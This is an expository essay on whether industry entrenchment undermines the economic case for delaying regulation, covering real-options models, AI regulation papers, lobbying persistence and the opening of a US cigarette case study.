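# Industry Entrenchment and the Option to Regulate Later

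## The option to regulate later and the assumption that it stays open

The option to regulate is a government's ability to adopt a rule now or at a later date it chooses. Economists borrowed the word "option" from finance, where it means the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a set price. They also borrowed the argument that waiting is valuable if a rule is hard to undo and a few years will show whether it is needed. The gain from deciding after learning more, compared with committing now, is the option value of waiting.

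While a government waits, the industry grows and may gain money, users, jobs, allies and legal protections that make later regulation harder, a process known as entrenchment. A government that waits so that it can decide well could then lose the ability to decide at all. This worry has come up over cigarettes, financial derivatives, ride-hailing, social media and cryptocurrency, and now over artificial intelligence. Whether entrenchment defeats the case for waiting depends on the economic argument behind that case, which is fairly precise.

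### The value of not deciding yet

A sunk cost is one that can't be recovered by reversing the decision. Suppose a firm can build a factory this year or next, and the factory is useful only for making widgets. If the firm builds now and the price of widgets collapses, it can't recover its money. If it waits, it loses a year of profit but builds only if the price has held up. Economists call this choice a real option, "real" because it concerns a physical investment rather than a share. The usual test (build if expected revenue exceeds cost) omits the value of deciding next year with better information, a chance the firm gives up by building now.

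The environmental version goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. Both are about development that nobody can undo, for which the usual example is a forest. In a simple version from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, an owner can keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming. The farm's income is predictable, but the forest may or may not hold very valuable genetic information. If it does, keeping it is worth 320 in total. If it does not, keeping it is worth 60, while clearing it later brings 140. An owner who waits to find out therefore ends up with 320 or 140, rather than the 320 or 60 that would come from committing today to keep the forest forever.

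That extra value, which comes from learning before an irreversible step, is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The "quasi" only separates it from an older idea of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk. Fisher, returning to the subject in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), wrote it as a difference between two quantities:

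E[max{B(keep), B(clear)}] − max{E[B(keep)], E[B(clear)]}

Here B is the future benefit of each choice, and E is an average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand quantity is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the right-hand quantity is the result of choosing now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, even for someone indifferent to risk. But Fisher noted that the information has value only because the decision maker is free to postpone the project, so learning the truth about the forest after losing the power to choose would not benefit them.

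The theory began as an argument for caution about bulldozing land, but it can also be an argument for delaying regulation. When firms must scrap machines or redesign products to comply with a rule, the rule itself is the irreversible step, so keeping one's options open means not imposing it yet.

### When should a government act?

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), Pindyck turned this reasoning into a rule for governments, and a published version of the model followed in 2000. In the model, a pollutant builds up in the air or water. Each year a share β of emissions joins the stock and a fraction δ of the stock decays. Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of harm a year. The future value of θ is uncertain. It changes at an average rate α and fluctuates with volatility σ, as share prices do in standard financial models. At any moment the government can end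 emissions permanently, at a sunk cost of k for each ton of yearly emissions.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act once the harm avoided, in present value, covers the cost. With a discount rate r, that happens when θ reaches

k(r − α)(r + δ − α)/β.

Pindyck's answer is to multiply this threshold by g/(g − 1), where

g = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

Since g is greater than 1, the multiple is too, and the government should wait for stronger evidence of harm than the ordinary test requires. The size of g depends on the drift, the volatility and the discount rate. More volatility lowers g and so raises the multiple. Faster drift also raises the multiple, and a higher discount rate lowers it, though both also shift the ordinary threshold. The cost of the rule has no effect on g.

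Pindyck's example uses a discount rate of 4%, no drift, volatility of 20% a year and a rule that costs $2 billion. With these numbers, g is 2, the multiple is 2, and the threshold rises from $16 per ton to $32. If harm is now $20 per ton, the ordinary test favors acting, since the rule would avoid $2.5 billion of harm for $2 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But acting now would give up the option to adopt the rule later, which is worth $0.78 billion. That is more than the net gain, so the government should wait. At 40% volatility the threshold is about $60, and at 80% it is about $158, nearly ten times the ordinary threshold.

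This is not a general case for delay, and Pindyck does not present it as one. The case for waiting is strongest when the rule is hard to undo and the harm is easier to reverse, but pollution can be irreversible too. If damage lingers, early action has what he calls a sunk benefit, and slower decay of the pollutant lowers the threshold for acting. His *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) uses a simpler exercise to compare acting now with deciding in ten years. With similar numbers, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays at half the rate, acting now is better by $162 million. If the decay rate stays the same but society can recover 90% of the rule's cost by repealing it, acting now is better by $98 million.

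In these models, the government never loses its power to act. Pindyck writes in both papers that adopting a policy is rarely a now-or-never matter, and the models let the government choose any date. The value of not having acted yet includes a term for the right to act later, and that right ends only when the government uses it. The cost per ton, k, also stays the same however long the industry has had to build around the absence of a rule. In the 1998 model, a larger polluting industry makes the option more valuable, in direct proportion to its emissions, because there is more harm to stop, but in politics the same growth might make the option harder to use.

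Pindyck does note that major environmental policies are so difficult to agree on that governments are unlikely to revise them often. But he uses this point to justify treating adoption as a single event, so the difficulty hinders later revisions and never the first rule. The political economist Steven Callander has objected that a government that waits may lose its chance to act, which applies directly to the assumption that the first rule can always be adopted later.

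### The argument in small numbers

A simpler example has the same structure. A new technology is harmful with probability 0.5. A rule would have a sunk cost of 40 and be worth 100 if the technology is harmful and nothing if it is harmless. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so the rule passes the ordinary test.

Suppose that four years of waiting would reveal whether the harmful case is the true one. Delay reduces the benefit in that case by 10, because some of the damage happens in the meantime. The government then adopts the rule only in that case, so the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × (90 − 40) = 25, which is 15 more than that of adopting the rule now.

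The 15 is a net figure. Learning the truth is worth 20, because it saves the government from spending 40 for nothing in half of all cases. Delay costs 5, because it loses 10 in the other half. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these gross and net measures, which economists had often treated as the same. Quasi-option value corresponds to the 20, and the option value in Pindyck's tradition to the 15.

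| What changes in the example | Point at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| Benefit forfeited by delay, in the harmful case | 40 instead of 10 |
| Probability that the technology is harmful | 0.8 instead of 0.5 |
| Cost of the rule if the government adopts it in year four | 70 instead of 40 |
| Share of the 40 recoverable if the technology proves harmless | three quarters instead of none |

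So the result holds under fairly large changes in its inputs, which helps explain why the argument appeals to people who have thought about it. Waiting is still the better choice if the delay does three times as much damage as the example assumes. However, all of these break-even points assume that a government that learns in year four that it needs the rule can adopt it that year, and the figure of 25 makes no allowance for the possibility that it can't.

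### The argument applied to AI

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes a draft of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on regulatory cost-benefit analysis, which suggests treating a regulation with uncertain effects as an option where irreversibility matters. Economists have used real options reasoning both to oppose early AI rules and to defend them.

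*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the plainest case for waiting. Rinehart thinks that in a young market it is often better to accept the "pacing problem", the widening gap between fast technology and slow law, though most people who point to the gap want to close it. Laws written before anyone knows where the problems lie, he argues, are likely to misjudge them. He says regulators hold a real option, meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. They also have existing tools to use while they wait. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, on top of consumer protection law, product recalls and anti-discrimination cases.

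The list of existing powers is the best part of the argument, since an agency can use a power it already has without a new vote. But the list does not cover rules that need a new statute, which a legislature would have to pass when the industry will be larger and will have its own views. Rinehart describes technology companies pressing for federal frameworks over state laws, and Meta backing a federal bill on children's apps to reduce its own legal risk. Yet he values the option to regulate later as if this lobbying could not affect whether the option remains available.

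The International Center for Law & Economics makes a related case for forbearance in comments on AI policy. It adds that future AI rules should have sunset provisions, which end a rule on a set date unless the government renews it. This proposal depends even more on the option to regulate staying open, because the government would have to overcome opposition again to renew a rule, and the industry may be larger by then.

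Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, use the same theory but reach a more cautious conclusion. Writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and some of the possible harms are close to existential. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and treat the regulatory framework as an investment that includes options to delay, expand, revise or abandon. To use those options, officials must keep monitoring the technology and be willing to reopen old decisions. But a government can be willing to expand a rule and still lack the votes, so the option to expand depends on future power as much as the option to delay does.

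Formal models of AI regulation pay close attention to irreversibility, but they treat it as a property of the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. A disaster may be coming, and if it comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that there will be none, so the best plan is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the paper's illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, the expected wait for it (if it is coming) is 20 years, and half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows faster still, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology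 does more damage when it goes wrong.

Private firms would move faster than this, since they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose either a tax on use, set sector by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a chosen date. Because this regulation starts early, the government does not have to impose controls for the first time on a mature industry, but it does have to maintain them for decades while the excluded firms watch others profit. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in a footnote that taxes imposed after a disaster may not be credible, but only because the taxes would not change firms' choices by then. They do not discuss whether the government could still get such a tax passed.

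Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning. The alternative is learning by doing, where harms show up only through real use, and it can reverse the model's advice. Suppose that adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the probability of harm is 0.4. The first period then loses 0.2 on average. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and in the 60% of cases where it is safe, society gets the benefit again in the next period. With next period's gains counted at 0.9 of their value, this adds 0.54 on average, which exceeds the first-period loss and makes it better to adopt at once.

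If adoption is irreversible, the conclusion is weaker. A planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial. In the reversible case, a regulator who sees harm sets adoption to zero in the second period without loss. Gans argues that harms seen in real use are plainly real, which motivates regulators to respond firmly. That motivation might outweigh entrenchment in some industries. But the policy that produces the most learning also makes the industry as large as it can be when the regulator tries to shrink it. Gans leaves the concentration of market and political power outside the paper's scope.

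The most recent of these models combines both kinds of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that knows more about its technology than the regulator does and is more willing to take risks. They show that a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives society the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know or want. It is also the only such policy that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never do better by dropping it later.

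Time-consistency settles only part of the matter, by giving a regulator under this scheme no reason to back down later. The model still gives the regulator the power to impose the cap in every period, backed by an infinite penalty, however large the firm has become. Only the technology is irreversible in the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge this gap in their discussion, allowing that policy action might never materialize even if it is warranted.

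### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge made the missing point in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, before any of the AI papers were written. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the passage. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult. His example was the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

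Rinehart and Collingridge agree that early regulation suffers because regulators know too little about the technology. Rinehart expects regulators to keep their authority as they learn more, while Collingridge argues that they learn about a technology's effects through its spread, which also makes it hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that new technologies are still changing and that their effects become visible only as firms deploy them, scale them up and embed them in social and economic life. If this is right, a government that waits for evidence cannot assume that regulating will be as easy once the evidence arrives.

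Collingridge described late change as "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". Expense and difficulty are different problems, and expense is easier to fit into the economics. In the small example, the rise in a rule's cost from 40 to 70 over four years wipes out the gain from waiting, and a careful analyst could include that rise in the calculation. Difficulty means that a rule can fail even when it remains well worth its cost to society, because the people who would pay for it have become numerous, rich or well organized enough to stop it.

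## What changes when the chance to regulate can be lost

Collingridge's dilemma does not depend on politics. Roads and suburbs would have made the car hard to control even if carmakers had never lobbied. Entrenchment is a more specific claim about political power, and it requires explaining where that power comes from and why it grows while the government waits.

### A race between learning and lobbying

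*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. Callander thinks regulating a familiar technology is easy, because the government can adopt the best rule before the industry becomes strong. With a new technology, nobody yet knows the best rule, and by the time policymakers have learned it, the industry may be able to block it.

Callander adopts Gans's assumption of learning by doing and adds that an industry gains political power as it grows, so the government's ability to reverse adoption, which Gans fixed in advance, declines. There is no easy way to gain time, because holding the industry back protects the government's authority but slows the learning that justified waiting.

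Why would growth bring power? Callander relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that interest groups predict political outcomes better than opinion polls do. Politicians can ignore people who dislike a policy but won't change their vote over it. They pay attention to groups that can deliver votes, directly or indirectly, and Callander lists four things that determine how many votes a group can deliver:

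- numbers, meaning the voters who work in the industry or elsewhere in its value chain
- message, meaning how sympathetic the public is to the group
- money
- coverage, meaning where those voters live, given the electoral system

An industry's revenue or stock market value is only a rough guide to how entrenched it is. A less profitable business with workers in every district may be harder to regulate than a hugely valuable company that has a few thousand employees in one safe district and little political influence beyond its money.

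Callander's chapter is a short essay with no equations and very little data. It makes a plausible case that large industries are powerful, which few people would dispute. It is less clear why an industry should be better at keeping its freedom from a rule than it was at winning it. An older economic model is more helpful on this point.

### Why firms pay more to keep a policy than to get one

In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) question the usual explanation for why bad policies last, which is that a policy creates beneficiaries who then organize to defend it. If farmers can organize well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organized to obtain it had it never existed. The subsidy would then exist today whatever the government did in the past. For past policy to help explain why the subsidy exists now, having the subsidy must change what its beneficiaries do.

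Their answer is sunk investment. In their two-period model, a single firm can operate in sector A or sector B and pays a cost each time it moves. A government policy makes sector B more profitable but costs citizens more than the firm gains. In the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The politician cares about both society's total wealth and his own consumption. He will give up w dollars of society's wealth for one dollar of his own consumption, so a higher w means he is more self-interested.

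Suppose the firm earns 10 per period in sector A. In sector B it earns 16 with the policy and 5 without it. Moving costs 4, and the policy costs citizens 14 in any period when the firm is in B. These illustrative numbers satisfy the model's conditions. The table shows the position at the start of the second period.

| | Firm is in A | Firm is already in B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 16 − 4 = 12 | 16 |
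| Firm's profit without the policy | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 2 | 10 |
| Society's wealth with the policy | 12 − 14 = −2 | 16 − 14 = 2 |
| Society's wealth without the policy | 10 | 6 |
| Society's loss from the policy | 12 | 4 |
| Contribution the politician requires | 12/w | 4/w |

The firm's willingness to pay for the policy rises from 2 to 10 once it is in B. The increase is twice the moving cost because a firm in A would have to spend 4 on moving before it could benefit from the policy, while a firm in B has already spent it and would have to spend another 4 on moving out if it lost the policy.

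The price of the policy also falls. If the politician refuses it, a firm in B has to move, and the politician cares about the cost of moving because it is a real loss to society. A firm in B therefore gets the policy if w is above 0.4, while a firm in A gets it only if w is above 6, which describes a very self-interested politician. When w is between 0.4 and 6, the policy depends on where the firm is located.

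The first-period policy can in turn determine where the firm locates. When w = 1, the politician values a dollar for himself as much as a dollar of public wealth. If the policy is in force in the first period, a firm that starts in A earns 24 over the two periods by moving to B, net of the 4 it pays the politician, and only 20 by staying. It therefore moves and then buys the policy again. Without the policy in the first period, it would earn only 13 by moving, so it stays in A and never finds the policy worth buying.

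This applies to regulation if we take "the policy" to be the absence of a rule. Sector B is then a line of business that pays well only while the government leaves it alone, and the 14 is the harm that business does to everyone else. Firms would pay little to keep the business free of rules before they have built it, but a lot afterwards.

In this version, the same rule, with the same firm and politician, has a permanent effect if it is imposed before the firm enters B but lasts only one period if it is imposed afterwards. Still with w = 1, suppose the government imposes the rule for the first period only. If the firm has not yet entered B, it stays out, and the activity remains closed to it in the second period. If the firm is already in B, it earns 17 in total by staying through a bad period and then paying to have the rule removed, and 16 by leaving, so it stays.

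Coate and Morris prove a stronger form of their result, in which the first-period policy determines the second-period policy regardless of where the firm starts. With these numbers, that holds only for w between 0.5 and 0.8. If the firm starts in A, as a new industry does, the first-period policy determines the second for w between 0.5 and 6.

If the moving cost is zero, past policy has no effect on present policy. The model therefore predicts that entrenchment depends on how much firms have sunk into an unregulated business, and that size alone is not enough. Some of the resistance to a late rule is also reasonable in the model. Once the firm has invested, society's loss from leaving it alone falls from 12 to 4, so even an honest politician should be less eager to act.

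Applying the model to regulation probably understates the industry's advantage in one respect, because the firm in the model has to persuade the politician to enact a policy, while an unregulated industry only needs him to do nothing. Coate and Morris mention another theory of delay, from the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, that depends on the same bias toward existing policy, which stays in place unless people agree to change it.

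Several of the model's assumptions favor the firm, though. The most important is that citizens do not lobby, because the cost to each is too small to justify organizing. Coate and Morris say that their theory "critically depends" on this. If citizens could bid against the firm, a policy that reduced society's wealth would never survive. Real industries face organized opponents, such as unions, consumer groups and rival businesses, and the model applies less well where those opponents are strong.

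Competition within the industry can also weaken the effect. When many firms benefit from a policy, each would like the others to pay for the lobbying, and the effort may collapse. Coate and Morris show that there are also outcomes in which the firms share the cost and succeed. This should be easier in an industry with few firms.

Coate and Morris show that politicians may reject a policy that would benefit everyone for one period because they expect it to last into a later period, when it would do harm. Similarly, a government might forbid a useful trial of a new technology if it doubts that it could end the trial. An industry that wants room to experiment therefore has some interest in the government keeping the power to stop the experiments.

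### Why lobbying rarely stops

Lobbying has sunk costs of its own. A firm has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn the rules, and earn the trust of legislators. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) uses these costs to explain why the same firms lobby year after year.

Kerr and colleagues matched federal lobbying disclosures to the accounts of 3,260 publicly traded US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% of the companies lobbied in any of those years, and they had about four times the sales of the others. A firm that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before.

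This could simply mean that some firms always have a reason to lobby. To check, the researchers controlled for size, research spending, import competition and lasting differences between firms. In one of their main estimates, having lobbied the previous year still raised the chance of lobbying by about 65 percentage points. Another method, which they expected to underestimate the effect, gave 44 points.

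They also used a change in immigration law as a test. The H-1B visa lets US companies hire skilled foreign workers, up to a yearly cap. In 2004 a temporary increase expired and the cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Congress had fixed the expiry date years earlier, so lobbying that year could not have affected the timing. Among 171 firms with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6% to 12% in a year. Every firm lobbying on the issue in 2004 had lobbied on something in 2003, but only half had lobbied on skilled immigration. Firms with no lobbying operation almost never started one, even when they depended heavily on the visas. In the full sample of 3,260 firms, only Nike began lobbying on skilled immigration from 2004 to 2006 after not lobbying on anything in the previous three years.

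For a young industry, these costs help create a regulatory window, a period when a government could realistically adopt a substantial rule. Firms without lobbyists may be slow to respond to a bill that would hurt them. Once they have paid to start lobbying, they can switch issues at little cost. About 60% of the firms that lobbied in two consecutive years changed their list of issues in the second. A company might open a Washington office to ask for tax credits and use it two years later to oppose a safety rule.

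The study is limited as evidence of entrenchment because it covers only listed companies up to 2006, and a well-funded startup today might enter politics faster. It also measures who lobbies much more than who wins. The technology firms mostly lost the visa fight. Congress added 20,000 visas for people with advanced degrees but left the general cap at 65,000, and the deadlock over raising it lasted at least another decade. Deadlock defeated these firms because they needed Congress to pass something, but it would be enough for an industry trying to prevent a first rule.

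### Blocking a rule and shaping it

So far the industry has wanted the government to stay away, but powerful firms sometimes want regulation. Callander argues that the first firms to succeed in a market are the first to gain political power, which they can use against competitors as well as regulators. If a newcomer has a better technical approach, the established firms can lobby for standards that favor their own. Newcomers who expect this will copy the established approach, and the industry may get stuck with the approach it happened to try first.

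George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. His main reason, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), is that a few firms with a great deal at stake have more incentive to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Influence does not require bribery, because regulators may depend on the industry's expertise or hope to work there later.

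A rule can help large firms even if they did not write it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Frey and Presidente found that the law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Johnson and colleagues found that the market for website technology became more concentrated, as sites moved to large vendors that could afford to comply. None of the studies measured the gain in privacy or showed that large firms designed the law to have these effects.

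Industry influence that blocks a rule takes away the government's ability to adopt it. Influence that shapes a rule leaves that ability intact but may lead to a weakened late rule, which a government adopts after delay and which delivers only part of the public benefit an earlier version would have delivered. Anyone counting only the laws that eventually passed would miss this loss. But industry support doesn't prove that a rule is weak. A firm may support a strict rule because it already complies and its rivals don't.

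### How likely must survival be?

The survival probability is the chance that the government can still adopt a rule once it has learned that the rule is needed. In the economic case for waiting, this probability is implicitly 1. The calculations below examine how far it can fall before waiting becomes a mistake. They are original extensions of the small example and of Pindyck's model, and their inputs are illustrative.

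In the small example, acting now is worth 10 and waiting four years is worth 25. If the survival probability is q, the value of waiting becomes

0.5 × q × (90 − 40) = 25q.

Waiting is better than acting now only if q, the chance that regulation is still possible after the wait, is above 0.4. Over four years, the risk of losing the option can therefore be at most about 20% a year, since an 80% chance of keeping it each year leaves a 41% chance of still having it at the end.

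In this example, a government should wait even if it will probably lose its chance to regulate, because waiting saves it from a useless rule half the time. This may surprise many people who worry about entrenchment. But the answer changes quickly as the initial probability of harm rises.

| Probability that the technology is harmful | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if survival is certain | Survival probability at which they are equal | Yearly loss risk that this allows |
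|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 35 | 0.86 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | none |

So entrenchment matters most when the evidence leans toward harm but isn't conclusive. At 0.5, a government can take a considerable political risk to learn more, but at 0.7, even a 5% chance each year of losing the option to regulate is too much.

The length of the wait also matters. If learning took ten years instead of four and nothing else changed, the break-even yearly risk at a probability of 0.5 would fall from 20% to about 9%. This calculation favors waiting, because it leaves out the additional damage that ten years of delay would normally do.

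A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic if Callander is right that authority erodes as the industry grows. Suppose the risk of losing the option is 5% in the first year, then 10%, 20% and 40%. The option again has about a 41% chance of surviving all four years, but an 86% chance of surviving the first two. Most of the danger comes in the last two years, so a government might sensibly wait two years and then decide on the evidence it has.

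Now suppose the late rule is certain to pass but weaker. If it still costs 40, waiting is better only if the late rule delivers more than two-thirds of the remaining benefit of 90. If weakening the rule reduces its cost in the same proportion, waiting is better as long as the rule keeps more than 40% of its strength. The first case seems closer to a rule that has many exemptions but still costs firms money, and the second to a rule that covers fewer firms.

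If the chance to regulate has a 0.7 probability of surviving and a late rule delivers three-quarters of the remaining benefit at full cost, waiting is worth about 9.6, slightly less than acting now. With only one of these risks, waiting would still be worth more.

In the example, waiting is worth 10 when the option to regulate has a 0.4 probability of surviving, and would be worth 25 if the option were certain to survive. A measure that guaranteed the government's ability to act later would therefore be worth up to 15, more than the net gain from adopting the rule today.

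### Expiry in Pindyck's model

In Pindyck's model, the government can wait for any length of time, so a single four-year deadline does not fit. The natural way to add political risk is an expiry rate, the yearly rate at which the option to regulate is lost for good. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a similar problem, in which a firm's project might suddenly become worthless, for example because a competitor brings out a better product. They showed that such a project is equivalent to an option with an uncertain expiry date, and that one can solve the problem by adding the expiry rate to the discount rate.

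The same step works for the term g in Pindyck's formula. With an expiry rate of λ and no drift,

g = ½ + √[¼ + 2(r + λ)/σ²].

The ordinary cost-benefit threshold still uses r alone, because the risk of losing the option doesn't change what the rule is worth once in force. The table uses the numbers from Pindyck's example, in which the ordinary threshold was $16 per ton. The table's expiry rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance of losing the option within a year.

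| Expiry rate | Chance that the option survives four years | Threshold multiple | Harm per ton at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | $32.00 |
| 0.05 | 82% | 1.60 | $25.50 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.46 | $23.30 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 1.33 | $21.30 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.21 | $19.40 |

Even a small risk of losing the chance to regulate has a large effect. An expiry rate of 0.05 removes about 40% of the extra margin that the option to wait had added, and each further increase in the rate removes less. In Pindyck's example, where the harm is $20 per ton, the government should still wait at an expiry rate of 0.2. It should act now only if the rate is at least 0.36, which would leave less than a one-in-four chance of being able to act after four years.

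The multiple never falls below 1, however high the expiry rate. The risk of losing the option weakens the argument for waiting, but it does not increase the rule's benefits. Entrenchment alone therefore cannot justify a rule that fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. Adopting such a rule early would require a further reason, for example that the ordinary test leaves out part of the harm.

Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021) find that a monopolist whose option to invest may expire invests earlier but on a smaller scale. The analogy with government is loose, but it suggests that a country worried about losing its chance to regulate might do better with an early, modest rule than with a full one.

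### When harm makes regulation possible

All of these calculations depend on the probability that the government can still act if the technology turns out to be harmful, which is easy to misjudge. Losing the power to restrict a harmless technology does no damage, so only the harmful cases matter, and the probability in those cases may be much higher than the average. Suppose a government would keep its ability to act in 70% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, or 40% of cases overall. The relevant probability is then 0.7, and waiting is worth 17.5, well above the 10 from acting now.

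We have good reason to expect a difference of this kind, because people who would never have followed a debate about a hypothetical risk may change their vote after a disaster. In Callander's terms, the industry's message collapses. Coate and Morris assume in their model that the politician's character does not depend on what happened in the first period, and they concede that their result might fail if voters reacted to the policy by electing someone less willing to trade public wealth for private gain.

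This is probably the best reply to the entrenchment argument, and for some technologies it may be right. It works best for harm that is sudden, visible and easy to trace. A disease that appears decades after exposure creates less pressure than an explosion does, and an industry can dispute the cause for years. Firms with harmful products also have more to lose from a rule than firms with safe ones, so they'll spend more to stop it.

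Even if the public reliably reacts to a disaster, the harm has to happen first. If the government can act only after a disaster, and the disaster reduces the value of the late rule in the small example from 90 to 60, waiting is worth 10, the same as acting now, even if the chance to regulate is certain to survive. If the disaster reduces the value any further, the early rule is better. A government acting in a crisis may also address the wrong problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that vivid events lead to overreaction in some areas and neglect in others.

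### Early rules have defenders too

The mechanism that protects an unregulated industry can also protect a rule. Firms that have spent money on compliance lose some of that investment if the government repeals the rule, and they may not want competitors to avoid a cost they have already paid. Companies that sell compliance services have a more direct interest in keeping the rule. Coate and Morris cite the economist Dani Rodrik, who argued in 1991 that an economic reform is more likely to last if private firms invest heavily in response, because those firms then support it.

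They use this to explain how lenders such as the World Bank could change a country's policies permanently with a temporary loan. If the loan leads the government to drop a harmful subsidy for long enough that the subsidized firm leaves the sector, buying the subsidy back is no longer worthwhile for the firm. In the numerical example, with w between 0.5 and 0.8, the firm would then pay at most 2 for a policy that would cost it between 15 and 24.

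This makes early regulation more attractive to anyone confident that the rule is right. It is also what advocates of waiting fear, because a rule with its own defenders is harder to reverse than one that every firm wants repealed. Persistence therefore increases the harm from a mistaken early rule as well as the harm from acting too late, and which effect is larger depends on the industry.

### Six questions for real industries

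Nobody can observe a survival probability directly. History shows whether a government acted, but not how likely it was to succeed. The record of an industry can still show whether an opportunity closed, how long it stayed closed and whether the industry closed it. Cigarettes, derivatives, ride-hailing, social media, cryptocurrency and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the firms that build them) are all known for political fights, so they probably make entrenchment look more common than it is. Six questions make the cases comparable:

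1. When did evidence of harm become credible? Delay before that point may have been sensible learning, while delay afterwards needs another explanation.
2. How large was the industry at that time? Money is the easiest thing to measure, but users, jobs and their location matter as well.
3. What stopped the first serious attempt to regulate, and does industry power explain it? A bill can also fail because it was badly written, because voters disliked it or because legislators honestly doubted the evidence.
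4. Did a law remove or bar the authority to act? One common form is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. A legal bar is easier to identify than political influence, and it can outlast the coalition that passed it.
5. What made action possible again, and after how long? If the answer is a disaster, the damage counts as part of the cost of waiting.
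6. How does the late rule compare with the first proposal? It may be weaker or better informed, or it may mainly protect the firms that were already there.

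## Cigarettes in the United States, 1964 to the present

On January 11, 1964, the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health official, released an expert committee's report on smoking. The committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and add substantially to the national death rate, so the government could hardly claim afterward that it was still waiting for evidence. Researchers had been publishing strong evidence since about 1950, so one could date the credible evidence earlier, but the public took longer to accept it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, 44% of Americans in 1958 believed that smoking caused cancer, and 78% did by 1968.

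By 1964, the tobacco industry was old and very large. The Saturday Evening Post's *Crash Effort for a Safer Cigarette* (1964) put its yearly revenue at $8 billion, $7 billion of it from cigarettes. The industry supported 100,000 factory workers and 1.5 million retail outlets, and generated more than $3 billion a year in excise taxes. The Post put the number of tobacco farmers at 750,000, while Time's *Tobacco Still Smoking* put it at 400,000. On either count, Callander's list would predict a powerful industry, with growers concentrated in a few states and shopkeepers in every district. The industry also had many customers, since 42.4% of adults smoked in 1965, according to the CDC's *SGR Anniversary Reflections* (2024).

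The report frightened many smokers, but only briefly. Americans bought 494.5 billion cigarettes in 1964, only 3% fewer than in the record year of 1963, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare What's Happened to It* (1965). Sales set new records in 1965 and 1966, as American Heritage's *Hazardous to Your Health* recounts.

### A warning label, and a bar on other warnings

The Surgeon General's committee called for remedial action but did not specify any. Seven days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule. The final version, issued in June 1964, would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The FTC planned to enforce the rule from January 1965, but Congress asked for a six-month delay and then replaced the rule with a law. The U.S.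 Supreme Court recounts this history in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

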